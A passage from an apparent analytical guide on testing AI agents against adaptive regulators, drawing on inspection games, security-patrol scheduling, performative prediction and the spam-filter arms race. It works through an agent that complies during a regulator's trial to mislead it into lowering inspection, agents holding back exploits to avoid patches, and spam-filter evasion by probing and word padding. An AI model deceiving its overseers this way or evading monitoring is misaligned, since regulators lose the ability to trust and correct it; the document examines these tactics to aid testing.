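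Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that enforcers did the opposite of what Tsebelis predicted. In their online experiment with 675 people, one participant could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%. Higher chances cost more. The potential thief knew the fine but not the chance of detection. Enforcers chose more detection at higher fines when a participant had set the fine, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Potential thieves expected roughly the same chance of detection whatever the fine, but took the money less often when the fine was high.

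This is only a partial test of Tsebelis's argument. The enforcers paid for detection and earned nothing by catching anyone, so a selfish enforcer would have chosen the minimum level of detection whatever the fine. Their choices probably reflect how seriously they took the job. Participants also chose the highest fine in only 4 of 151 groups, so the pattern at that fine rests on very few decisions.

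The equilibrium is therefore a poor predictor of how a change in the fine will affect violations by people. There is little reason to assume that it predicts an artificial agent's behaviour any better, and a tester can check by varying the fine.

### The value of commitment

As in the factory example, the regulator does better if it can commit to an announced inspection rate. Here a rate just above 20% deters the agent and lowers the regulator's average cost from 2 a day to about 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Fines also become useful again, since with a fine of 80 a rate just above 11% is enough and the cost falls to about 0.22. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen make this point about moving first.

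The regulator needs to choose carefully how far above 20% to go, because at exactly 20% the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. If it complies, the regulator's cost is 0.4, but if it violates every day, the cost is 0.4 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4. The usual solution, a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that an indifferent follower (here, the agent) does what the leader (the regulator) prefers. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action, which avoids this risk, or a random mixture at which the follower has an equally good reply that hurts the leader.

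The regulator can break the tie by inspecting slightly more often. But an agent that gains 12 from a violation, not 10, has a threshold of 12/52, or 23%, and would violate every day if the regulator inspected at 21%. Inspecting at 25% deters both agents and costs 0.5 a day. This small safety margin is worth adding because it costs 0.1 a day, while underestimating the agent's gain would cost about 16.

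Commitment helps the public only if the regulator cares about the harm. *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) analysed a version of the game in which the inspector moves first, and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. The payoffs in the Leipzig experiment suggest how something like this can happen. The inspector earned 10 points for catching a thief and bore none of the victim's loss. With the fine of 6, an inspector who committed to inspecting slightly more than 83% of the time would stop all theft and lose about 4.2 points a round. At slightly less than 83%, everyone would steal and the inspector would earn about 4.2 points. A program that plays the regulator in a test has the same incentive to keep violations going if it is rewarded for each one it catches.

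### Many targets, few patrols

Most regulators have more places to watch than inspectors to send. A *Stackelberg security game* describes this problem. As *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) sets it out, a defender divides limited resources among a set of targets, and an attacker observes the defender's strategy and picks one target. The defender's payoff depends on which target the attacker chose and whether a patrol was covering it. The *coverage probability* *x*ₜ is the chance that a patrol is at target *t*. If an attack there is worth *R*ₜ to the attacker when no patrol is present and *P*ₜ when one is, the attacker expects

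*x*ₜ*P*ₜ + (1 − *x*ₜ)*R*ₜ

Suppose a harbour has a fuel depot worth 10 to an attacker, a ferry terminal worth 6 and a pier worth 2. The defender has one patrol boat, the attacker gets nothing if the boat is there, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the boat always guards the depot, the attacker goes to the terminal and gains 6. If it spends a third of its time at each place, the attacker goes to the depot and expects to gain 6.7. The defender does best by keeping the boat at the depot 62.5% of the time and at the terminal 37.5%, so that the attacker expects to gain 3.75 at either. The boat never guards the pier, because an attack there would gain only 2, which is less than 3.75.

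In a case this simple, the defender can find the answer by raising coverage at the most attractive target until it is only as attractive as the next one, then raising both together until the boat's time runs out. When the two sides value outcomes differently, the defender can solve a separate problem for each target *t*, finding the coverage that serves the defender best while keeping *t* the attacker's best response. Each problem is a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers solve these quickly. The defender then adopts the best solution.

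There are more than 17 trillion ways to place 10 patrols among 100 targets, so a program that lists every arrangement soon becomes useless. Solvers work with the probability that each target is covered where they can, and otherwise consider only part of the list at a time. Real schedules add further constraints. For example, an air marshal who flies out must then board another flight from the airport where the first one landed, with enough time in between.

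The model also assumes that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities, which are hard to learn by watching. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that surveillance probably isn't enough to learn them in its own setting, but argues that preparing for a well-informed attacker is safer than guessing what the attacker doesn't know. The harbour game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and in such games the assumption doesn't change the best plan.

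### Los Angeles and Boston

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to choose which roads into the airport get a checkpoint and which of the eight terminals get a dog patrol. According to An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, ARMOR models several types of attacker with different abilities and preferences. Since the police cannot know which type they face, the program computes the schedule that does best on average across all the types. ARMOR's algorithm could not handle the thousands of flights that US air marshals protect each day, so a related system called IRIS, in use since 2009, uses a faster one.

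In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling its patrols in the Port of Boston with a program called PROTECT (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The designers first treated every potential target as a separate stop, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and boat crews felt micromanaged. They then grouped the targets into nine patrol areas. Each patrol starts and ends at the base, and in each area along the route the crew makes anything from a quick pass to a longer, more effective check.

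PROTECT merges routes that protect the same areas equally well and drops any route that another one beats. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut the memory needed from 540 megabytes to 20. PROTECT then calculates how often to use each remaining route and draws actual patrols at random.

The earlier systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT uses *quantal response*, a model of people who choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes, and who make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If attacking target *i* has an expected payoff of *G*ᵢ, the attacker chooses it with probability

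*q*ᵢ = exp(*λG*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*λG*ⱼ)

*λ* measures how careful the attacker is. When *λ* is zero, the attacker chooses completely at random, and as *λ* grows, the attacker approaches perfect rationality. Under the harbour plan above, the depot and terminal are each worth 3.75 to the attacker, and the pier is worth 2. An attacker with *λ* = 0.5 would choose the pier 17% of the time, and one with *λ* = 1.5 would choose it 3.5% of the time.

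There were no data for estimating a terrorist's *λ*. Coast Guard experts suggested a broad range, and the researchers settled on 0.5 to 4 because attackers below 0.5 were close to random and those above 4 were close to perfectly rational. They chose 1.5 because a defender who assumed that value did best on average against attackers across the range.

In simulations, the resulting schedule beat one designed for a perfectly rational attacker over this range. Its advantage grew when crews did not follow the schedule exactly. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker typically leaves several targets tied as the defender's worst case, so a lapse at any of them makes that worst case worse. The PROTECT schedule usually had only one such target. But the simulated attackers also followed the quantal response model, so these results show how well the schedule performs when *λ* is wrong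 and provide little evidence about attackers who think in some other way.

### Judging a patrol when nobody attacks

The researchers could count hake stalls in Chile and road accidents in Rajasthan. The Coast Guard could not evaluate PROTECT by counting terrorist attacks on Boston harbour, because they are so rare that a year without one would have been likely under any patrol schedule. An and colleagues used indirect evidence instead.

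They compared patrol records from before and after the change. Under the old human-made schedules, the boats went out much less on one day of the week and much more on another, and on some days they visited less valuable areas more often than valuable ones. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. This is good evidence that an observer would find the new patrols harder to exploit, but it doesn't show whether any potential attacker was observing them.

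A Coast Guard team that plays the part of attackers with ties to al-Qaeda also assessed the port before and after the change, and judged that the patrols had become a stronger deterrent. Unlike the simulations, this assessment involved people who can think of things the model leaves out. But the same team had given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

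Crews reported more illicit activity after the change, and no such reports had been documented before it. Port businesses commented that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", although it had no additional boats. An and colleagues treat these reports as evidence for the system. The new guidance or more diligent record-keeping could equally explain them, and we can't separate these explanations without a comparison port.

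A random schedule can look as if it isn't random. During a 60-day test, the Coast Guard noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, a given hour has about an 8% chance of never being chosen, so on average about two hours will be missing. A regulated firm that watches for two months could likewise mistake a chance gap for a rule.

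### Repeated attacks and attackers who mislead

Poachers, unlike terrorists, attack repeatedly. An and Tambe call the resulting problems *green security games*. The defender patrols for a month or so, studies where the illegal activity occurred, and makes a new plan. Poachers have less at stake in each attempt than terrorists do, so they watch the patrols less carefully and make more mistakes. Their repeated attacks give the defender data for learning how they choose targets.

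PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) applies this approach to poaching. It uses records of past poaching to predict where snares are likely to be and suggest patrols. Those records are biased because rangers can find snares only where they walk. In field tests in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers found more signs of poaching per kilometre patrolled in areas that such a model had rated high-risk than in those it had rated low-risk. This supports the predictions but doesn't establish that poaching fell, since poachers who lose their snares in one valley may set the next ones in another.

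*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) is one of many papers on defenders who learn as they play. The defender usually aims for low *regret*, the gap between its total losses and those of the best single strategy in hindsight. A defender can learn an attacker's payoffs during play if the attacker takes the best available option each time. But an attacker who knows that the defender is learning may do better by taking a worse option for a while.

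Suppose the regulator in an inspection game knows that the agent loses 40 from a detected violation, but not that it gains 10 from an undetected one. The regulator tries inspection rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, in that order, for ten days each. After each trial it finds out whether the agent violated, and it stops if so. It then adopts the lowest rate at which the agent complied.

An agent that follows its immediate interest complies when the inspection rate is 50% or 25%, then violates at 12.5%. This earns it 3.75 a day, or 37.5 over the trial. The regulator returns to 25%, and the agent earns nothing more. A more patient agent complies throughout the trial and gives up the 37.5, so the regulator concludes that 6.25% is enough and adopts it. The agent then violates every day, earns about 6.9 a day, and recovers what it gave up within six days. The regulator's costs average almost 19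 a day, compared with 0.5 if it had stayed at 25%.

The regulator could suspect the trick by calculating how little the agent would have to gain from violations to find them unprofitable. With a 6.25% inspection rate and a loss of 40 if caught, the gain from each violation would have to be less than 2.7. If market prices or past cases suggest a gain nearer 10, the agent's good behaviour during the trial is a reason to keep inspecting.

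## Who adapts faster, and why it changes the outcome

The patient agent in the last example could mislead the regulator because the regulator acted on each trial as soon as it ended. A slower regulator would have been harder to mislead but would also have taken longer to find a good inspection rate. How quickly each side responds to the other can change who has the advantage, and sometimes whether their behavior settles at all.

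### How speed decides who leads

In the Stackelberg games described so far, the regulator led and the agents followed. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that these roles depend on how often each side updates. Suppose a regulator revises its rule once a year and the agents reconsider their behaviour every week. The agents have time to find their best response to each rule, so the regulator is the leader and should choose its rule with that response in mind.

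If the regulator instead revises its rule every hour while the agents act weekly, it will find its best response to whatever they do long before they act again. The agents gain little by responding to the current rule, which will soon be replaced. They do better to choose the action that leads to the regulator's response they like best, which makes them the leaders and the regulator the follower.

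Ride-sharing platforms use pricing algorithms that raise fares when few drivers are available. Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed that drivers occasionally logged off together, waited for fares to surge, and then logged back on. The tactic worked because the algorithm responded quickly; drivers could not have afforded to stay offline for a month while someone reviewed the fares.

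### A case in which both sides prefer a fast regulator

Zrnic and colleagues work through an example in which a regulator predicts an outcome from a feature that people can manipulate, much as a lender uses a credit score. In its simplest form, each person has a true feature *x*₀, with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome *y* = *x*₀ + noise. The regulator sees only *x* = *x*₀ + *μ*, where *μ* is a shift that everyone adds. The shift can be at most 2. The regulator predicts *θx*, where *θ* is the weight it gives the feature, and its loss is half the squared error. The agents want high predictions, so they gain *θμ*. The regulator's average loss is

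½(1 − *θ*)² + ½*θ*²*μ*²

plus a noise term that no choice of *θ* can reduce. The first part is the cost of giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the cost of being fooled by the shift.

If the regulator leads, the agents shift by the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses, so its best weight is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. If the regulator follows, it resets the weight to 1/(1 + *μ*²) after each shift of size *μ*, so the agents gain *μ*/(1 + *μ*²). This gain is largest when *μ* is 1, where it equals 0.5. If the agents shifted by 2 instead, the regulator would cut the weight to 0.2 and their gain would fall to 0.4.

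| | Weight | Shift | Regulator's loss above noise | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator leads | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Regulator follows | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both sides do better when the regulator is fast, because the agents then have a reason to shift less. A slow regulator can't get the same result by choosing a weight of 0.5, because the agents would shift by 2 and the regulator's loss would rise to 0.625. If the agents could shift by no more than 1, they would shift by 1 in either case, and the regulator's speed would make no difference.

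The example depends on the rather artificial restriction that the regulator cannot subtract a constant from its predictions. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so subtracting a constant would cancel the shift completely, whichever side led. Zrnic and colleagues also analyse logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, in a case where only people with the unfavourable label manipulate their features. They prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In their simulations, both sides did better with the agents leading in some settings, and the order made no difference in others.

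### What the reversal assumes

The theory depends on a wide gap in speed. The proofs describe what happens as the number of fast updates between two slow ones grows without limit, and the simulations used 100 or 200. Neither provides much evidence about a regulator that is only twice as fast as the agents.

The agents must also learn without regret, meaning that their average result approaches what they would have achieved by repeating the best single action throughout. Against a fast regulator, that comparison must include how the regulator would have reacted to each action. An online seller who tries a new listing every day might learn those reactions, but a firm that changes its tax plan once a year would probably struggle to.

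Whether following helps the regulator depends on both sides' payoffs. Following would hurt the regulator in the earlier inspection game, where it could deter violations at a cost of about 0.4 a day by committing to an inspection rate. If it instead responds quickly to the agent's violation rate, the agent can violate at random on slightly less than 10% of days. Each inspection would cost 2 and prevent slightly less than 2 in harm on average, so the regulator never inspects and loses almost 2 a day.

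Agents may be able to choose their speed too. If both sides prefer to lead, both have a reason to slow down, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that this might prevent any interaction.

### Reasons to update slowly

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study the problem of the patient agent in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. One remedy is for the regulator to wait before using what it has seen.

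Suppose the agent values a payoff in the next round at *γ* times the same payoff now, and each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1. If the regulator waits *D* rounds before using an observation, misleading it can only affect payoffs at least *D* rounds away. Together these are worth at most *γ*ᴰ/(1 − *γ*) to the agent now, so it won't give up more than that to mislead the regulator. With *γ* = 0.9, a delay of 10 rounds gives a limit of 3.5, which rules nothing out because the agent can't lose more than 1 in a single round. A delay of 50 rounds gives a limit of 0.05, so the regulator can treat the agent's behaviour as close to a best response, but a poor rule stays in place for longer.

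Fast updating can also hurt regulators that compete with one another. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates many banks and loan applicants who gradually adopt whatever strategies are working best. Moderate banks accept good applicants but can't detect faked applications. Strict banks reject the fakes but also reject good applicants who haven't paid to improve their applications.

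In one version of the simulation, 85% of applicants are good, and the banks end up either strict or moderate. Bad applicants fake in both cases. If the banks become strict, good applicants pay to improve, and the banks earn an average of 17 per application. If the banks become moderate, good applicants don't, and the banks earn 9.5. When banks adapted as fast as applicants, 30% of the starting points led to the moderate state. When they adapted five times as fast, 52% did.

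The equations suggest why. A moderate threshold gives banks a higher payoff as long as enough good applicants haven't improved their applications. Fast banks adopt it before those applicants have time to change, and the applicants then have no reason to. Couto and colleagues note that this result doesn't fit easily with that of Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from having many banks instead of one decision-maker. Neither paper tests its predictions on real institutions, so a tester has little basis for assuming that faster regulation is better or worse in general.

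### When repeated retraining settles

Many regulators repeatedly collect recent data, fit a new model to it and put that model into use, rather than calculating a best response. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when the model changes the data. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

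Let *θ* stand for the numbers that define the model, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Each retraining sets *θ*ₜ₊₁ to the value with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ), the data from the previous model's use. A model is *stable* if retraining on *D*(*θ*) returns the same *θ*. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower average loss when each model is measured on the data people produce while it is in use.

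Retraining settles if people don't react too strongly. The *sensitivity* *ε* limits this reaction: if the model's parameters change by some distance, the data can move by at most *ε* times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of data by the average distance that the data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss also matter. The loss must curve upwards by at least *γ* as the parameters move away from their best value, and its slope must not change faster than a rate *β* when the parameters or the data change. If

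*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is less than 1, and the process converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there is no guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails.

An example in the original paper shows how retraining can fail. A model predicts a number from 0 to 1. If the prediction is at least ½, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Smugglers might behave like this if they avoid a road whenever the police expect them there. With retraining, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each one is as wrong as possible. A constant prediction of ½ would be wrong by only ½, but retraining on the latest data would never produce it.

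Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on 18,357 real credit records, with invented applicants who could manipulate three of the ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity and failed to settle at high sensitivity. A version that adjusted the model in small steps also settled at low sensitivity, even though none of the sensitivity levels tried met the theorem's condition for that version, so retraining can succeed when the condition isn't met.

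### A stable rule can be the worst one

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable model can be the worst available choice even when retraining reliably leads to it. Their abstract example can describe a regulator that runs a scheme for firms to report their own violations. The regulator chooses an effort *θ* between 0 and 1. Firms' participation, *z* = 0.75*θ*, rises with that effort. The scheme's benefit is *θz* and its cost is ½*θ*².

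At full effort, participation is 0.75 and the net benefit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The regulator then treats participation as fixed at 0.75. On that assumption, the best effort is 0.75 and the net benefit should rise to 0.28. But when the regulator cuts its effort, participation falls to 0.56 and the net benefit drops to 0.14. At the next review, the regulator lowers its effort to 0.56, and the cuts continue until the scheme disappears. Each time, the regulator correctly calculates the best effort for the participation it observes, but is worse off after making the cut.

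The sensitivity here is 0.75 and *γ*/*β* is 1, so the convergence condition holds. Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, but in this example that limit is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of possible efforts. A tester who reports that the regulator's rule has stopped changing therefore still has to check whether the rule is good.

The theory of performative prediction also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which may not hold when agents learn. The Chilean vendors got better at evasion during the month, so the same inspection schedule could have produced different behaviour in the first week and the fourth. A regulator that goes back to an old rule may face agents who have learned since the rule last applied.

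### Enforcement that keeps cycling

Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, model a simpler kind of feedback that can also go on forever. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Punishment grows when defection is common and relaxes when cooperation is common. Let *x* be the share who cooperate and *p* the intensity of punishment, from 0 to 1. With the values used in one of their examples, the equations are:

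- change in cooperation: *x*(1 − *x*) × *A*
- change in punishment: *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*x*)

*A* is the advantage of cooperating over defecting:

*A* = *x*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *x*)(2*ηp* − 0.6)

The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep *x* and *p* between 0 and 1. The term (1 − 2*x*) makes punishment rise when fewer than half the population cooperate and fall when more than half do. When a defector meets a cooperator, punishment takes part of the defector's gain, and a share *η* of that penalty goes to the cooperator as compensation.

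When few people cooperate, punishment rises until cooperating is more rewarding than defecting, and cooperation spreads. Once more than half cooperate, punishment relaxes, defecting becomes more rewarding again, and cooperation falls. The long-run behavior depends on *η*. At *η* = 0.8, the swings die down and the population settles with half its members cooperating and *p* at 4/9. At 0.6, cooperation and punishment repeat the same loop indefinitely, and its size depends on where they started. At 0.4, the resting point is unstable and the cycling continues. At 0.2, the population can get stuck with nobody cooperating and punishment at its maximum.

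Faster enforcement would not stop the cycling in these equations. Multiplying the second equation by a constant speeds up the cycles but doesn't change which values of *η* let the population settle. The regulator can help the population settle by compensating cooperators more, because this makes cooperation worthwhile even while defection is still common.

Average cooperation can be the same whether behaviour settles or cycles. Punishment returns to its starting value over one complete cycle, which by the second equation implies that average cooperation is exactly one half, the same as the settled level at *η* = 0.8. Cooperation at any single moment could be far higher or lower than that, so the test should record behaviour throughout the run.

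Ke and colleagues offer no data, and the population in their model can only switch between two known behaviours. The model can explain why violations return after enforcement relaxes, but it can't represent an agent that discovers a new exploit.

### Reporting the number of attempts per update

In a test, the *update ratio* is the number of attempts an agent gets between one regulator update and the next. It can change the result even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of discovering a working exploit. The agent then uses that exploit at every attempt until the next update, when the regulator patches it completely and the search starts again. If there is always another exploit to find, the expected results are:

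| Attempts per regulator update | Attempts that break the rules | Different exploits found per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 24% | 4.0 |
| 100 | 81% | 1.0 |

A tester who used only the first setting might call this agent fairly safe. One who used only the last might call it a persistent cheat but, having seen the fewest exploits, could also conclude that the rules had few loopholes. Testers should therefore report the ratio and repeat the test at several values, such as 1, 10 and 100.

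There is some evidence that the ratio matters for language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model set income-tax rates for simulated workers, played by copies of the same small model, who chose how many hours to work. Both sides adapted in context. Social welfare reached 62% of the estimated optimum when the workers had 8 steps between tax changes, 65% with 16, 85% with 64 and 90% with 128. Increasing the interval to 256 steps brought no further gain. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so with 64 steps or fewer, the tax-setting model evaluated each tax before they had finished responding to it.

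The experiment also varied the total length of the runs, from 310 steps at the shortest setting to 6,000 at the two longest, and the extra time may explain part of the improvement. Any tester who changes the ratio faces this problem. Over 2,000 attempts, a regulator that updates after every attempt makes 2,000 updates, while one that updates after every 100 makes 20. Limiting both regulators to 20 updates would give the agent facing the first regulator only 20 attempts. It makes sense to run the comparison both ways, once with equal experience for the agents and once with equally developed rules.

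Evaluators who train the agent during a test should also report how many training updates it receives for each one the regulator receives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a tax simulation in which the planner sets rates once every *T* steps while the workers act at every step. A training procedure separately updates the parameters of both sides, so the number of worker updates per planner update can differ from the number of actions per tax change.

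A low violation rate under fast patching could mean that the agent had no time to find an exploit, or that it was holding back to avoid provoking a patch, like the agents who shifted by 1 when they could have shifted by 2. The tester can help separate these explanations by stopping the updates and telling the agent they have stopped. An agent that was holding back can use its best exploit immediately, while the agent in the table would need another 20 attempts on average to find one.

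## Spam filters and payment fraud: repeated detection and evasion

Spam filters and bank fraud teams have faced adaptive opponents for more than twenty years. A spammer may not know that a filter has started blocking their messages, and a bank may not learn for months that a payment was fraudulent. Each side therefore works hard to keep the other from finding out what it has done, whereas the models of update speed mostly assume that each side soon learns how the other has responded.

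### One full cycle on Facebook

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook defended its site in 2011. Its software checked everything users read or posted, about 25 billion actions a day. The paper divides the contest with attackers into four phases and illustrates them with a *phishing* campaign, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords.

In the *attack* phase, Facebook had not yet noticed the phishers, who were using accounts they had taken over to message hundreds of the owners' friends. The messages had predictable subject lines and a link to a phishing page. Any friend who entered a password there gave the phishers another account to send from.

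In the *detect* phase, the software has detected the campaign but can't stop it yet, because training a model on the new messages and loading it onto the servers takes time. The *defence* phase starts when the block takes effect and lasts until the phishers notice it. In the *mutate* phase, they look for a way around the block. These phishers broke up the familiar text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread their messages over different channels. Once that worked, a new attack phase began.

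Facebook then turned to signals other than the text: users' spam reports, the internet addresses the phishers connected from, and the odd formatting itself. The address check was effective because it forced the phishers to hide behind proxies and *botnets*, which are networks of hijacked computers. This campaign ended, but Stein and colleagues write that similar attacks happen all the time.

Phishers profit during the attack and detect phases, so Facebook tries to shorten those and lengthen the other two. In one campaign plotted in the paper, the software detected the attack only in hour 8, after it had grown exponentially. The engineers therefore accept a cruder filter if it is ready sooner. They would rather have a filter with 2% false alarms today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. To lengthen the mutate phase, they favour checks on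 things that take attackers money or effort to change, such as internet addresses, over things that are easy to change, such as the wording of a message.

### Hiding or delaying the response

Attackers can use a filter's visible decisions to work out its rules. Suppose a spam message contains 16 suspicious phrases, and only one of them triggers the filter. A spammer can find that phrase in four tests by sending half of the remaining candidates each time and checking whether the message arrives. If each result takes a day, the search takes four days, or one day if the spammer has enough accounts to test all 16 phrases in parallel. If every message appears to arrive, the spammer can't tell which phrase triggers the filter.

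Facebook disguised its response by letting suspected phishers see their own messages on the site while hiding those messages from the intended victims. Attackers also plant test accounts to check whether their messages get through, and the engineers tried to mislead attackers who used them.

If an attack works for *a* days before a block takes effect, and the attacker then needs *b* days to notice and evade it, the attack works for *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If each period is one day, the attack works for half the time. Hiding the block so that evasion takes nine days cuts this to a tenth. Waiting three days before blocking, instead of one, triples *a*, so it helps only if it also more than triples *b*. This could happen if the wait lets an enforcer find all of an attacker's accounts and close them together. Waiting is much less likely to help against an attack that grows by the hour.

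Disguising a block can harm honest users, who can't complain if they don't know that a filter is hiding their messages. Stein and colleagues don't compare hidden blocks with visible ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A test that copies this tactic should record what the agent could see, because an agent that keeps trying a blocked exploit may not know about the block.

### A filter that expects disguise

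Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this contest as a game between a *classifier*, a program that sorts messages into spam and genuine mail, and a spammer. The spammer can change a message's features, such as its words, but each change reduces the spammer's gain. They point out that methods for tracking gradual change in data don't solve the problem, because these methods ignore that the data may be changing in response to the classifier.

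The classifier in the paper is *naive Bayes*, then the standard method for spam. It gives each word a score,

log [*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | genuine)]

which is positive for words that are more common in spam. It adds up the scores, adjusts for how common spam is and how costly mistakes are, and blocks the message if the total is above zero.

Suppose the adjustment is −1, "free" scores 2 and "pills" scores 3. The message "free pills" then totals 4, and the filter blocks it because the total is above zero. The spammer can add innocent words at a cost of 1 each. "Meeting" scores −2.5 and "attached" scores −2.2, so adding both brings the total to −0.7 and the message gets through. If a delivered message is worth 5, the spammer gains 3 after costs. If it is worth only 1.5, the spammer's best response is to leave the message unchanged, because the added words cost 2. In general, the spammer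 finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the total to zero or below, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

The improved classifier works backwards. For each incoming message *x*′, it finds every original message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam)

It also adds the probability of *x*′ itself if the spammer would have sent that message unaltered. In the example, genuine mail rarely combines "free pills" with "meeting attached", but spammers produce this combination when they disguise "free pills". If 61 messages contain all four words and 60 of them are disguised spam, the odds of spam are 60 to 1.

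Whether the filter should block such a message depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Dalvi and colleagues gave the classifier 1 point for each correct decision, −1 for each spam message it let through and −*L* for each genuine message it blocked. Under these payoffs, it should block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + *L*)/2. The threshold is 5.5 with *L* = 10 and 50.5 with *L* = 100, so the filter blocks the message at both values. With *L* = 1,000 the threshold is about 500, and the filter should deliver the message even though it is almost certainly spam.

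The paper tested both classifiers on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with a simulated spammer who could make up to 20 changes per message. These are the results with *L* = 10:

| Filter and spam | Spam missed, out of 481 | Genuine mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, innocent words added | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter, innocent words added | 93 | 0 |
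| Ordinary filter, synonyms swapped in | 408 | 2 |
| Improved filter, synonyms swapped in | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam messages got all of them past the ordinary filter. The improved filter recovered the whole loss and also blocked fewer genuine messages. A spammer who can disguise a message rarely sends it undisguised, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be genuine than it would be if spammers could not disguise their messages.

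When the spammer and the classifier both kept adapting, they never reached an equilibrium, and the classifier's average payoff alternated between two values. In the example, once spam is full of "meeting" and "attached", the retrained filter no longer treats those words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer switches to "seminar" and "thesis". At the next retraining, "meeting" no longer appears in spam, so the filter treats it as innocent again and the spammer can go back to it. This happens because each new model learns only from the latest round. A filter that also kept old examples might avoid it.

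The improved filter's good results depend on having the spammer's true costs and correctly predicting the disguise. They also assume that the spammer knows the ordinary filter's scores exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this last assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to learn about a filter. They found efficient ways to reverse engineer filters that add up scores, and demonstrated them on real spam data. Keeping the scores secret therefore protects a filter only to the extent that it limits what attackers can learn by testing.

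### Which spam tricks died out

Real spam has a longer history than any simulation, and much of what researchers know about it comes from SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to the message's score if it finds it. The filter normally treats a message as spam once its score reaches 5.

Pu and Webb used these rules in 2006 to track how common each trick was from month to month. They called a trick *extinct* if it fell to almost nothing and *co-existing* if spammers kept using it even though filters could detect it. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages collected in South Africa between 2003 and 2007:

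| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existing | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

The similar figures for extinction are less reassuring than they look because Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. These also count a trick as extinct if it was consistently absent, so some of the "extinct" tricks may never have appeared in the South African mail.

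Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, had a better design. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Pairing every filter with every year's spam let them separate changes in the spam from changes in the filter, and testers can do the same with saved versions of an agent and a regulator. Most tricks became rarer after a release began to detect them, but some became more common:

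| Trick | Year of first rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Illegal characters in the subject | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sender's computer named after its numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
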